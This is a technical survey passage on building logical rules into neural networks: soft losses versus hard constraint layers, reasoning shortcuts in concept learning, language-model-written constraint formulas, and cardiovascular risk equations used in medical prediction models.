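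The most recent figures are higher. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification*, Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2026) used a fuzzy loss to make predictions such as "maple" agree with broader ones such as "tree". The two levels agreed on 97.4% to 97.9% of CIFAR-100 pictures and over 99% of wildlife photographs in another collection, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Their network also represents uncertainty in a new way, so the fuzzy loss may not be the only cause of these results. They note that other differentiable logics come close to perfect agreement but can reduce accuracy.

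Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, found that the weight of the logical loss relative to the ordinary loss strongly affects results and is hard to tune. Increasing this weight doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the formulas. A guarantee requires a layer that can only output permitted answers.

A network can still violate the rules even when they are evaluated for each new input. In *Learning to Reason*, Srinivas, Niemeijer and Köster (2026) moved fuzzy rules out of the loss and into a module that raises or lowers the network's class scores for every picture, including new ones. The module only adds a correction to each score, so a sufficiently confident network can override the rules.

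## Networks built so that a rule always holds

A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule can still break it. The alternative is to build the network so that its output obeys the rule for every input and any setting of the weights, both during and after training. Most constructions handle only one form of rule, so the right construction depends on the rule's form.

### Class hierarchies

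*Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) presented C-HMCNN, a network for classes that contain other classes, as "fish" contains "shark". An ordinary network first gives every class a score. A final layer then replaces each score with the highest score among the class and all its subclasses. If "fish" has 0.4 and "shark" has 0.7, "fish" becomes 0.7. A class can never score lower than one of its subclasses, so the network can't predict "shark" without also predicting "fish", whatever the threshold for predicting a class.

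This layer can cause training to raise the score of a wrong class. Suppose a picture shows a fish that isn't a shark, and the ordinary network gives "shark" 0.3 and "fish" 0.1. The layer raises "fish" to 0.3, so the final "fish" score depends only on the "shark" score. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy with respect to "shark" is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9. Training therefore raises the "shark" score and leaves the original "fish" score unchanged. The problem grows with the depth of the hierarchy. If a wrong class has the highest score and lies below ten correct ones, the usual loss lowers its score only if it is already above 0.91.

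Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that a correct class can take its score only from subclasses that are also correct. In the example, the gradients become 1.4 for "shark" and −10 for "fish", so training lowers the "shark" score and raises the "fish" score.

On eight datasets of gene functions, an ordinary network whose violations were corrected only after training had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.225. Training with the layer raised this to 0.237, and the new loss raised it to 0.241. C-HMCNN was tested on 20 datasets in all and beat the existing methods on 17.

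### Zero probability for forbidden answers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, introduced a final layer that accepts any propositional formula, provided the formula compiles into a circuit of manageable size. For an input x, the probability of a whole combination of answers y is

p(y | x) = q(y | x)·c(x, y)/Z(x).

Here q is the probability before the rule applies, c is 1 if the rule allows the combination and 0 if not, and Z is the total probability of the allowed combinations under q.

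In the earlier example, exactly one of the labels "cat", "dog" and "horse" is correct, and the allowed combinations had a total probability of 0.488. Dividing each allowed combination's probability by this total raises "only cat" from 0.336 to 0.69, and every forbidden combination gets a probability of exactly zero.

The layer's loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy minus the semantic loss, whereas training with a semantic loss adds the two. If the picture shows a cat, the layer's loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, which is the cross-entropy of 1.09 minus the semantic loss of 0.72. Because the layer discards forbidden combinations, its loss does not penalize the network below it for giving them probability. Removing the layer after training could therefore leave more violations than ordinary training would.

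Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the video game Warcraft II, each divided into a 12-by-12 grid of squares. The network had to mark the path between two corners whose squares had the lowest total weight.

| Method | Single squares correct | Whole path correct | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.7% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Semantic loss | 97.7% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 96.3% | 78.2% | 100% |

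The layer got slightly fewer individual squares right, probably because its mistakes are complete alternative paths, which can differ from the right one in many squares. These paths are usually close to optimal, whereas a broken path is useless. Part of the gain may come from this layer's q rather than from the rule, because q can represent dependencies between squares, while the other two networks treat them as independent.

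A comparison with C-HMCNN on 12 hierarchical tasks also suggests that these dependencies matter. Neither method ever broke the hierarchy, but on 11 tasks the probabilistic layer more often got all of an example's labels right. For pictures of microalgae, it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for C-HMCNN.

The main drawback is the time needed to compute Z, which is proportional to the product of the sizes of two circuits, one for q and one for the rule. This is still far more efficient than listing alternatives. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier layer that takes the rule as a list of "or" cases would need trillions of cases for the path task.

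### Numbers kept within bounds

Programs that generate artificial patient records often give a patient a maximum haemoglobin level below the minimum. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested five such programs, and on one dataset all five broke at least one known rule in more than 95% of their records. Their remedy is a layer that processes the values in a fixed order and moves each into the range that the rules and the earlier values allow:

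corrected value = min(max(raw value, lower bound), upper bound).

Suppose the maximum must be at least the minimum, and the minimum must be above 5. Before training, the layer combines these rules into a third, that the maximum must be above 5. Without the third rule, the layer might accept a maximum of 3, which leaves no possible value for the minimum. If the network outputs a maximum of 7 and a minimum of 3, the layer keeps the 7 and raises the minimum to just above 5. If both are 3, it raises both above 5.

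The result depends on the order in which the layer processes the values. If the network predicts a maximum of 12 and a minimum of 14, the layer lowers the minimum to 12 when it processes the maximum first, and raises the maximum to 14 when it processes the minimum first. The values that the network predicts best should therefore come first. The correction also blocks part of the training signal. While the layer holds the minimum at 12, small changes in the raw minimum don't affect the output, so the gradient with respect to it is zero.

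*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) offers such "shield layers" as a software package, for linear inequalities and propositional rules. Users can train a model with a shield or add one to a finished model, which is useful when the model belongs to someone else. In the paper's comparisons, training a model with a shield made the artificial records it generated more useful for training other models, whose average F1 rose from 0.430 to 0.458. On driving videos with 243 rules, such as that nobody is both a pedestrian and a cyclist, average precision rose from 0.288 to 0.303.

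Linear inequalities can express only some rules. If two records satisfy them, so does their average. They therefore can't express that a patient receives either no drug or at least 50 mg, because the average of 0 and 50 mg is 25 mg, which the rule forbids. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extended the layer to inequalities joined by "or". The extended layer would change a dose of 20 mg to 0 and a dose of 30 mg to 50, the nearest allowed value in each case.

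This flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the number of combined rules can grow faster than any polynomial. When Buleshnyi and colleagues tried the extended layer on their artificial tasks, preparing the rules timed out for those with tighter constraints. On the others, the layer made numerical predictions less accurate than leaving them uncorrected, while a solver that searched for the nearest permitted answer made them slightly more accurate. Stoian and Giunchiglia had found improvements on all their datasets, but they were generating plausible records. Correcting values one at a time may be good enough for that but still move a prediction away from the right answer.

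### Monotone networks

A monotone network fixes the direction of an input's effect, as in the earlier design with only positive weights on the paths from blood pressure to risk. One way to keep these weights positive is to write each as e^a and train *a*. Because e^a is always positive, ordinary gradient descent works without checking the weights' signs. The weights that connect age to the first layer can have either sign, so the direction of age's effect is not fixed.

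Many modern networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of their inputs. With positive weights, the slope of such a network's net output can only stay the same or increase as blood pressure rises, so the network can't learn a risk whose log-odds rise steeply up to a pressure of 150 and then level off. Logistic units make this shape possible because their output flattens at both ends.

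If very low blood pressure is also dangerous for some patients, their risk first falls and then rises with pressure. The rule that risk never falls as pressure rises is then wrong, and a monotone network can't represent the true relationship, whichever units it is built from.

### One condition for all pairs of entities

First-order rules are harder to build in because they cover so many cases. *Lifted Rule Injection for Relation Embeddings* (Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2016) presents a way to enforce some of them without groundings. The model extracts facts from text, such as who works where. It represents each pair of entities by a list of numbers t and each relation by a list r, and it scores whether the relation holds for the pair as r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … .

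Consider the rule that a professor at a university is also an employee of it. The difference between the two scores for a pair is

Σ (employeeᵢ − professorᵢ)·tᵢ.

If no t is ever negative, and every number in the "employee" list is at least as large as its counterpart in the "professor" list, this sum can't be negative. "Employee" then scores at least as high as "professor" for every possible pair, including pairs that don't appear in any text. For example, if "professor" is (1.0, 0.2), "employee" is (1.5, 0.2) and the pair is (0.5, 0.8), then "professor" scores 0.66 and "employee" scores 0.91.

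Demeester and colleagues kept the entity numbers non-negative by construction and penalised relation numbers in the wrong order. The rule can be broken during training until this penalty reaches zero, at which point it holds for all entities. Writing each "employee" number as the "professor" number plus e^a would make the rule hold from the start.

With 100,000 entities there are about ten billion ordered pairs, and a penalty on groundings can cover only a sample of them. With lists of 100 numbers, the lifted version needs 100 comparisons, however many entities there are. But the lifted version works only when the premise and the conclusion concern the same pair. The rule that trust is transitive connects three different pairs, so comparing two relations can't enforce it.

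### Soft and hard constraints on the same tasks

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a semantic probabilistic layer, a semantic loss and a network without constraints on 18 tasks. Each table cell gives the share of predictions that satisfied the rule, the accuracy on single outputs, and the F1 score, from 0 to 1. All figures use formulas written by experts. The first row averages the published results for the 18 tasks.

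| Task | No constraint | Semantic loss | Hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 74%, 88%, 0.71 | 83%, 88%, 0.72 | 100%, 88%, 0.73 |
| Sushi rankings | 6%, 76%, 0.16 | 88%, 72%, 0.18 | 100%, 70%, 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 11%, 88%, 0.74 | 23%, 93%, 0.85 | 100%, 90%, 0.79 |
| Warcraft paths | 86%, 91%, 0.78 | 91%, 90%, 0.77 | 100%, 94%, 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 63%, 99%, 0.52 | 70%, 99%, 0.53 | 100%, 99%, 0.35 |

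On average, the hard layer removed all violations without reducing accuracy. The semantic loss removed about a third of them. It might have done better with tuning, since Bortolotti and colleagues gave it the same weight on every task.

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. For sushi, the hard layer has the lowest accuracy but the highest F1. If a ranking of four items consists of 16 yes-or-no outputs, four of which are "yes", a network that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 75%, almost as high as the unconstrained network's 76%. On CIFAR-100, the hard layer lowered F1 considerably, mostly because precision fell from 0.66 to 0.32. The layer may have had to name a class for pictures on which the other networks gave no answer.

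### Constraints written by language models

Bortolotti and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language models can write the formulas. They gave open-weight models a description of each task and a list of its variables, then compared the combinations the resulting formula allowed with those the expert's formula allowed.

The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks when given a detailed description and asked to use a Python library as the output format. Sixteen of these formulas allowed exactly the right combinations. Two smaller models did worse, with OLMo 3 32B Think writing usable formulas for 12 tasks and Qwen3-8B for 11. With a shorter description, gpt-oss-120b wrote 16 usable formulas, only nine of which were exactly right. The experiments did not include the strongest commercial models, which might need less detail.

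These errors show that a hard constraint can exclude correct labels when it is too strict. In a puzzle about patterns of shapes, three of the generated formulas allowed only about 2% of the valid combinations and so excluded most of the correct labels. The table gives the same three measures as before, with the first checked against the expert's rule.

| Formula | Semantic loss | Hard layer |
|---|---|---|
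| Expert's | 70%, 87%, 0.80 | 100%, 87%, 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, detailed description | 42%, 83%, 0.75 | 100%, 80%, 0.70 |
| OLMo 3, short description | 36%, 81%, 0.70 | 100%, 70%, 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b, short description | 35%, 81%, 0.70 | 100%, 66%, 0.45 |

The hard layer reduced accuracy far more than the semantic loss did, because it gives an excluded label a probability of zero and training can never make the network predict that label. With the semantic loss, the labels train the network to give the correct answers while the formula penalises those answers. The resulting compromise satisfied the true rule much less often than the network without any constraint, which satisfied it 66% of the time.

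Formulas that were too permissive did little harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, two formulas that allowed about 19 times too many combinations lowered F1 with the hard layer by 0.06 to 0.07, about as much as exactly correct formulas from language models did. Training can still teach a network to avoid the extra combinations, but it can't restore combinations that a rule wrongly forbids.

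Surprisingly, formulas that came from short descriptions lowered the hard layer's F1 on sudoku by 0.23 to 0.49, even though they were logically equivalent to the expert's. The semantic loss depends only on which combinations a formula allows, but the layer attaches its parameters to the compiled circuit, and equivalent formulas can produce different circuits. This may explain the drop, though sudoku results also varied a lot between runs.

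A hard layer also enforces only the formula it is given. On the driving videos, a network built with the formula that Qwen3-8B wrote from a short description always satisfied that formula but never satisfied the expert's rules.

### Room for the data to correct a rule

People make such mistakes too. Suppose someone puts dolphins under "fish" in a class hierarchy. For a picture of a dolphin, the correct labels are 1 for "dolphin" and 0 for "fish", but C-HMCNN can't score "fish" lower than "dolphin". The loss is lowest when both scores are 0.5, and training on more pictures of dolphins won't change that. A KBANN network could unlearn the mistake, since its rules only set the starting weights.

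One reply to this objection is to give each rule a confidence weight w. The layer then multiplies the probability of a forbidden combination by e^(−w) instead of zero. In the cat example, a weight of 3 reduces the total probability of forbidden combinations from 0.512 to about 0.05. Training can adjust w along with the other weights. If every training label obeys the rule, a larger w always fits the data better, so the constraint gradually becomes hard, but if some labels break the rule, w settles at a finite value.

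However, with any finite weight, the rule is no longer guaranteed to hold, because a sufficiently confident network can raise the probability of a forbidden combination enough to cancel the factor e^(−w). The weight also doesn't identify which cases are exceptions, so the rest of the network has to learn that. If the exceptions are missing from the training data, w grows as if the rule had no exceptions.

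Letting training relax a rule within a fixed limit keeps part of the guarantee. For the hierarchy, the layer could require the "fish" score to be at least the "dolphin" score minus a margin s, which training adjusts but can't raise above the limit. With a limit of 0.3, the network could give a dolphin 0.65 for "dolphin" and 0.35 for "fish", so a threshold of 0.5 would correctly label it a dolphin and not a fish. The same margin would also let the "shark" score exceed the "fish" score by up to 0.3, unless each subclass has its own margin. Someone therefore still has to decide in advance how wrong each rule could be.

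## When a network satisfies the rules with the wrong concepts

A hard layer guarantees that a network's outputs obey a rule, but the outputs may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network predicts the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" from a camera image, and the rule computes the decision from them. If the training data contain only the correct decisions, the network may report every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should, and every decision obeys the rule.

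This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the rules and the labels while giving the intermediate concepts unintended meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of these shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. A shortcut has the lowest possible training loss, so longer training doesn't remove it. The network that took "neither character" for Mario would be one example. Takemura and Inoue distinguish this failure from vacuous satisfaction, in which the network satisfies a rule by predicting that its premise is false. Shortcuts require concepts without labels, so they were not a problem for the class hierarchies in the previous section, where every class had a label.

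### Two bits and their exclusive-or

In the smallest example, a network uses the same weights to read two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. Its only training label is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| True bits | Correct answer | Bits with 0 and 1 swapped | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
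| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives the right answer in all four cases. There are no other cases, so more data can't expose the mistake. With random starting weights, training should produce the swapped reading about half the time.

A network that reads both images together can go wrong in even more ways. It can read the pair 0, 0 as either 0, 0 or 1, 1 and still give the right answer, and each of the other three pairs also has two such readings. There are therefore 16 ways to read the four pairs that always give the right answer, and 15 of them misread at least one pair.

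### Counting the wrong readings

Let g be the true concepts in an example, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that computes the answer. Marconato and colleagues count the mappings α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The intended mapping, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition, and every other mapping that satisfies it is a shortcut. The count assumes that an image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

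If the data cover all combinations of concept values and the network can represent any mapping, each answer multiplies the number of mappings that satisfy the rules by M^M, where M is the number of combinations that produce that answer. Exclusive-or has two answers, each produced by two combinations, so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings satisfy it. For the sum of two digits, ten pairs add up to 9, so that answer alone multiplies the count by 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

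If every answer comes from exactly one combination of concepts, an unrestricted network can satisfy the rules only with the intended mapping. For two bits a and b, the formula 2a + b meets this condition because each of the four combinations gives a different answer. The rule "a or b" does not, because three combinations make it true.

The condition is easier to meet if the network reads each object separately with the same weights. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on shortcuts, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) report that the concepts are then learnable if repeating one concept in every position gives a different answer for each concept. Sums of two digits pass this test, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. A network that takes every 3 for an 8 would answer 16 instead of 6 for a pair of 3s. Exclusive-or fails the test because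 it is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

This guarantee is weaker for a network that gets some answers wrong. With two objects, the bound on the concept error grows with the square root of the answer error, so a network with 1% wrong answers could have a concept error on the order of 10%.

The data also have to include enough combinations of digits. Suppose a network is trained only on the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four images fit both sums. One of them reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

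### Checking a task before training

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) look for shortcuts before training. They give a logic solver the constraints, exclude the intended mapping and search for any other mapping that satisfies them. In one example, four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints require the first and fourth symbols to add up to 3, and the second and third to add up to 3 as well. Even if all four values must differ, eight mappings fit. Fixing the second symbol as 1 leaves two, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves one.

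Testing only swaps of two values can miss shortcuts. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Any swap of two values breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy every constraint. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large task.

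They tested the method on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues built to measure this problem and presented in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). The MNIST tasks use handwritten digits, the CLE4EVR and Kandinsky tasks use pictures of shapes, and the remaining two use driving scenes.

| Task | Network outputs | Wrong mappings | Wrong mappings with all values distinct |
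|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Each search took about half a second or less, partly because it stopped at 10,000 mappings. For the four tasks without digits, the researchers used only two to eight invented examples, so the full training data might exclude many of these mappings. The method also assumes that each symbol always gets the same reading, whatever appears next to it. It therefore finds one shortcut for the exclusive-or instead of 15, and a task that passes may still have shortcuts for a network that reads several objects together.

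Takemura and colleagues then removed shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. Fixing one output was enough for three of the digit tasks, while MNIST-EvenOdd needed two. BDD-OIA needed all 21, so the rules did not help identify the concepts. The procedure failed on CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA, which is hard to explain because fixing every output should leave only the intended mapping.

### Why losses and layers share the problem

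Logical losses and guaranteed layers both apply the rule to the concepts the network predicts. When those predictions have probabilities of 0 or 1, both methods give the same result as ordinary logic. The swapped reading of two bits therefore has a semantic loss of zero, and a layer that computes the exclusive-or assigns the correct answer a probability of 1. Increasing the weight of the loss doesn't help, because there is no violation to penalise.

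In 2023, Marconato and colleagues compared semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog, whose final layer computes the probability of each answer by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that produce it. The tasks included deciding whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd and adding two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination. Among networks that fitted the answers almost perfectly, all those trained on the three bits had learned a shortcut, reaching the right answers with the wrong concepts. On the addition task, 83% had learned one with semantic loss, 97% with DeepProbLog and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

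These networks could process all the inputs together. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the networks processed each digit separately but were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. Their F1 scores for the sums, out of 100, were 85 with DeepProbLog, 99 with semantic loss and 98 with Logic Tensor Networks. For the digits themselves, all three scores were below 1.

The gap was smaller but still large on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real traffic photographs where the network predicts what a car may do from 21 concepts. DeepProbLog had an F1 of 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. A network trained on concept labels reached 60.3 for the concepts, so the photographs contain much more information about them than DeepProbLog had learned to use.

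### Reusing and explaining the concepts

A shortcut does no harm if people only need correct answers to the original task, but it can cause errors when they use the concepts for something else. Suppose the network that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 has to compute "a and b" instead of the exclusive-or. It answers 1 for (0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), so it is wrong in two of the four cases.

Marconato and colleagues give a more dangerous example, an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights in an emergency. The new rule is correct, but an ambulance that follows it exactly will drive on when someone is crossing the road if it uses the network that reports pedestrians as red lights.

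Explanations fail in the same way. When the car stopped for a pedestrian, it would give a red light as the reason. This undermines one of the main reasons for using named concepts, that a person can check them. A formal proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" output is on would also provide little assurance that it stops for real pedestrians. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) therefore holds that a guarantee is useful only if the network's concepts mean what the person who wrote the rules intended.

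### Restricting the network or adding tasks

In the 2023 experiments, reading each object separately with the same weights reduced the share of networks with shortcuts to zero for both the three bits and the sums. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so a network that makes this swap gives wrong answers. Separate reading doesn't rule out the swap with two bits, because the answers are still correct. It is also not enough when the data omit most combinations, as in MNIST-EvenOdd. In photographs, software first has to locate the separate objects, and that software makes mistakes.

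Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts, because wrong concepts then have to give correct answers on every task to go undetected. On a small set of digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found a concept F1 of zero after training on sums alone and between 38 and 78 after training on products alone. Training on both raised the score to at least 98 with all three methods.

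The choice of tasks and examples still matters. Sums and products together leave four possible readings of the examples with 4 and 5 and with 3 and 2, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding an example with 5 and 3 would exclude the three wrong readings. The 2025 overview incorrectly states that the first two examples are enough to leave only the correct one.

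Additional rules can help in the same way as additional tasks. In the driving example, one could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that reports a pedestrian as a red light then breaks this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. This approach requires no concept labels, but the training data must include such pictures, and an expert must notice the ambiguity. For arithmetic, there may be no further rule to add.

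### Reconstructing the input

A second network can reconstruct the input from the predicted concepts, with a penalty for differences from the original. If the first network labels both 2 and 4 as "4", the second receives the same concept for both digits and can't reconstruct both accurately. The penalty therefore discourages mappings that merge concepts. In MNIST-Half, both wrong mappings merge digits, so reconstruction should exclude them.

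A reconstruction penalty, which requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts, can't rule out swapped concepts, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 for "1" and a 1 for "0". The second network also needs information about handwriting style to redraw the image, and if that information reveals the digit, the penalty no longer constrains the concepts. Street scenes are difficult to redraw in the first place.

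The table gives concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd for different additions to training. The entropy term rewards a network for using all concept values about equally often.

| Addition | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
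| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction alone did not help, which is consistent with the solver's result that one wrong mapping in this task keeps all ten digits distinct. No single addition worked reliably, and semantic loss did poorly even with all three. Marconato and colleagues suggest this is because the network trained with semantic loss predicts the sum through a separate layer, which leaves it more freedom.

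### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

If several concept assignments fit the data equally well, the network's probabilities could at least reflect that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving all these assignments equal probability. For two bits known only to differ, this means 50% for (0, 1) and 50% for (1, 0).

Many networks can't represent this because they predict each concept independently. As with the separate "cat" and "dog" outputs, a 50% chance for each bit would make the answer wrong half the time. Training therefore pushes the network to assign high probability to one reading without any evidence favoring it.

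A method called BEARS trains five to ten networks, rewards them for interpreting the concepts differently, and averages their predictions. In the driving example, the networks would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. According to Marconato and colleagues, BEARS identifies unreliable concepts better than other common ways of estimating uncertainty. It shows a person which concepts to distrust and which to label first, but doesn't correct them. Agreement is weaker evidence that a concept is reliable, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

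### Labels on concepts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, which brings back the instance-level knowledge that the rule was supposed to replace.

Very few concept labels may be enough if the network classifies each object separately. For two bits, one labelled image of a 1 rules out swapping 0 and 1, provided the network gives all 1s the same label. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) applies the same idea to sums, with one labelled image per digit. This works best when the network already represents images of the same concept similarly, as it does with handwritten digits. For scenes with several objects, *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a network with as little as 1% of the concept labels and passed its predictions to a program that learns logical rules.

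An unrestricted network may need a label for every combination of inputs. If it reads two bits together, labelling the pair (0, 1) determines nothing about the other three pairs. Once all four pairs have labels, the exclusive-or rule adds no information.

Concept labels can also conflict with the original task. On BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action F1 from 71.4 to 68.2. In many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had wrongly marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent, so the network learned to report them as absent too.

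## Clinical guidelines and risk formulas in medical prediction

Medicine has more written knowledge to build into a network than most fields. But doctors already act on this knowledge, and their decisions change the outcomes in the records. A network trained on those records can therefore learn to contradict a correct guideline. In other cases, the records are right and a risk formula does not fit the patients.

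### The Pooled Cohort Equations

The formula that Mei and colleagues injected was the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2013), in *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk*, introduced them for two American heart associations. According to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, a 2025 review, the equations come from studies of more than 24,000 Americans aged 40 to 79. They differ by sex and race but share one form:

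risk = 1 − S^exp(patient's score − mean score).

The score is a weighted sum of the patient's risk factors, and the mean score is the average score in the original studies. S is the share of people with the mean score who stay free of heart attack and stroke for ten years. If S is 0.95, a person with the mean score has a 5% risk. For a patient whose score is 0.7 above the mean, exp(0.7) is about 2.01, so the risk is 1 − 0.95^2.01, or 9.8%. The exponential multiplies the rate at which events occur, so every additional 0.7 in the score roughly doubles that rate.

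Merck Manuals' *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment (10-year, ACC/AHA 2013)* lists S as 0.9144 and the mean score as 61.18 for white men. A 55-year-old non-smoker with a total cholesterol of 213, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and an untreated blood pressure of 120 has a score of about 60.70 and a risk of 5.4%. Diabetes would add 0.658 to his score and raise his risk to 10.1%.

The equations are in wide clinical use, but they also break at least one rule that every doctor would accept, which is that smoking raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes. For white men, smoking adds 7.837 − 1.795·ln(age) to the score. At 55 this is 0.64, which multiplies the predicted rate of heart attacks and strokes by 1.9. At 75 it is only 0.09, and shortly before 79 it drops below zero, so a 79-year-old smoker has a very slightly lower predicted risk than a non-smoker of the same age.

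In 2023 the American Heart Association presented PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), a successor to older risk equations. Its equations don't use race and come from data on 3.2 million adults, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a sample representing 172.9 million Americans, PREVENT ranked people by risk better than the older equations and gave more accurate probabilities.

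The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline and uses PREVENT instead of the Pooled Cohort Equations, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. It recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5% and lists them as reasonable from 3%. These thresholds are lower than before because PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the old equations. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*, a 3% threshold with PREVENT selects about as many Americans as a 5% threshold did with the old equations. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, cautions that no prospective study has yet tested which thresholds are best for PREVENT.

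Such a change is awkward for a network trained on scores from the old formula. Those scores shaped the network's weights, so updating it requires computing new scores for every patient and retraining.

### The 2017 experiment

Mei and colleagues started with 54,482 people who had type 2 diabetes and no recorded heart disease or stroke. Only 12.8% had a total cholesterol measurement and 8.7% an HDL measurement. Local doctors advised against filling in missing laboratory values, so only the 4,143 patients with complete data remained. During the 44-month study, 1,535 of them (37%) were diagnosed with heart attack, stroke or a related disease.

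The Pooled Cohort Equations alone had an AUC of 0.653 on these patients, compared with 0.75 for white men and 0.80 for white women in the United States. Mei and colleagues suggested two reasons. All their patients had diabetes, which is only one risk factor among several in the formula, and the formula predicts over ten years instead of 44 months. They then tried four ways of adding the score to a model:

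- **Input feature:** the score is an additional column of data.
- **Teacher and student:** two networks train in turn. The teacher imitates the student and the score, and the student imitates the teacher and the real outcomes. Unlike the teacher in logic-rule distillation, this one has its own weights.
- **Joint target:** a single three-part network learns to predict both the score and the outcome. Mei and colleagues called this design KENN, for "knowledge-enhanced neural network". A later method of the same name, by Daniele and Serafini, is a layer that adjusts predictions to fit logical rules.
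- **Vote:** a weighted average combines the score with the prediction of a finished model.

The teacher-student version is simpler than it looks. Let ρ be the teacher's prediction, σ the student's, s the score and q the true probability of falling ill. With the published weights of 0.653 for the score and 1 for the outcome, each network trains on a blend of two targets. If both are flexible enough and have plenty of data, training settles where

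ρ = (σ + 0.653s)/1.653 and σ = (ρ + q)/2.

Solving these equations gives σ ≈ 0.72q + 0.28s. A single network trained on blended labels, with a weight of 0.28 on the score, would make the same predictions. The 55-year-old man with diabetes has a score of 0.10. If 37% of such men fell ill locally, the student would predict about 29%, and this error would not show up in the AUC.

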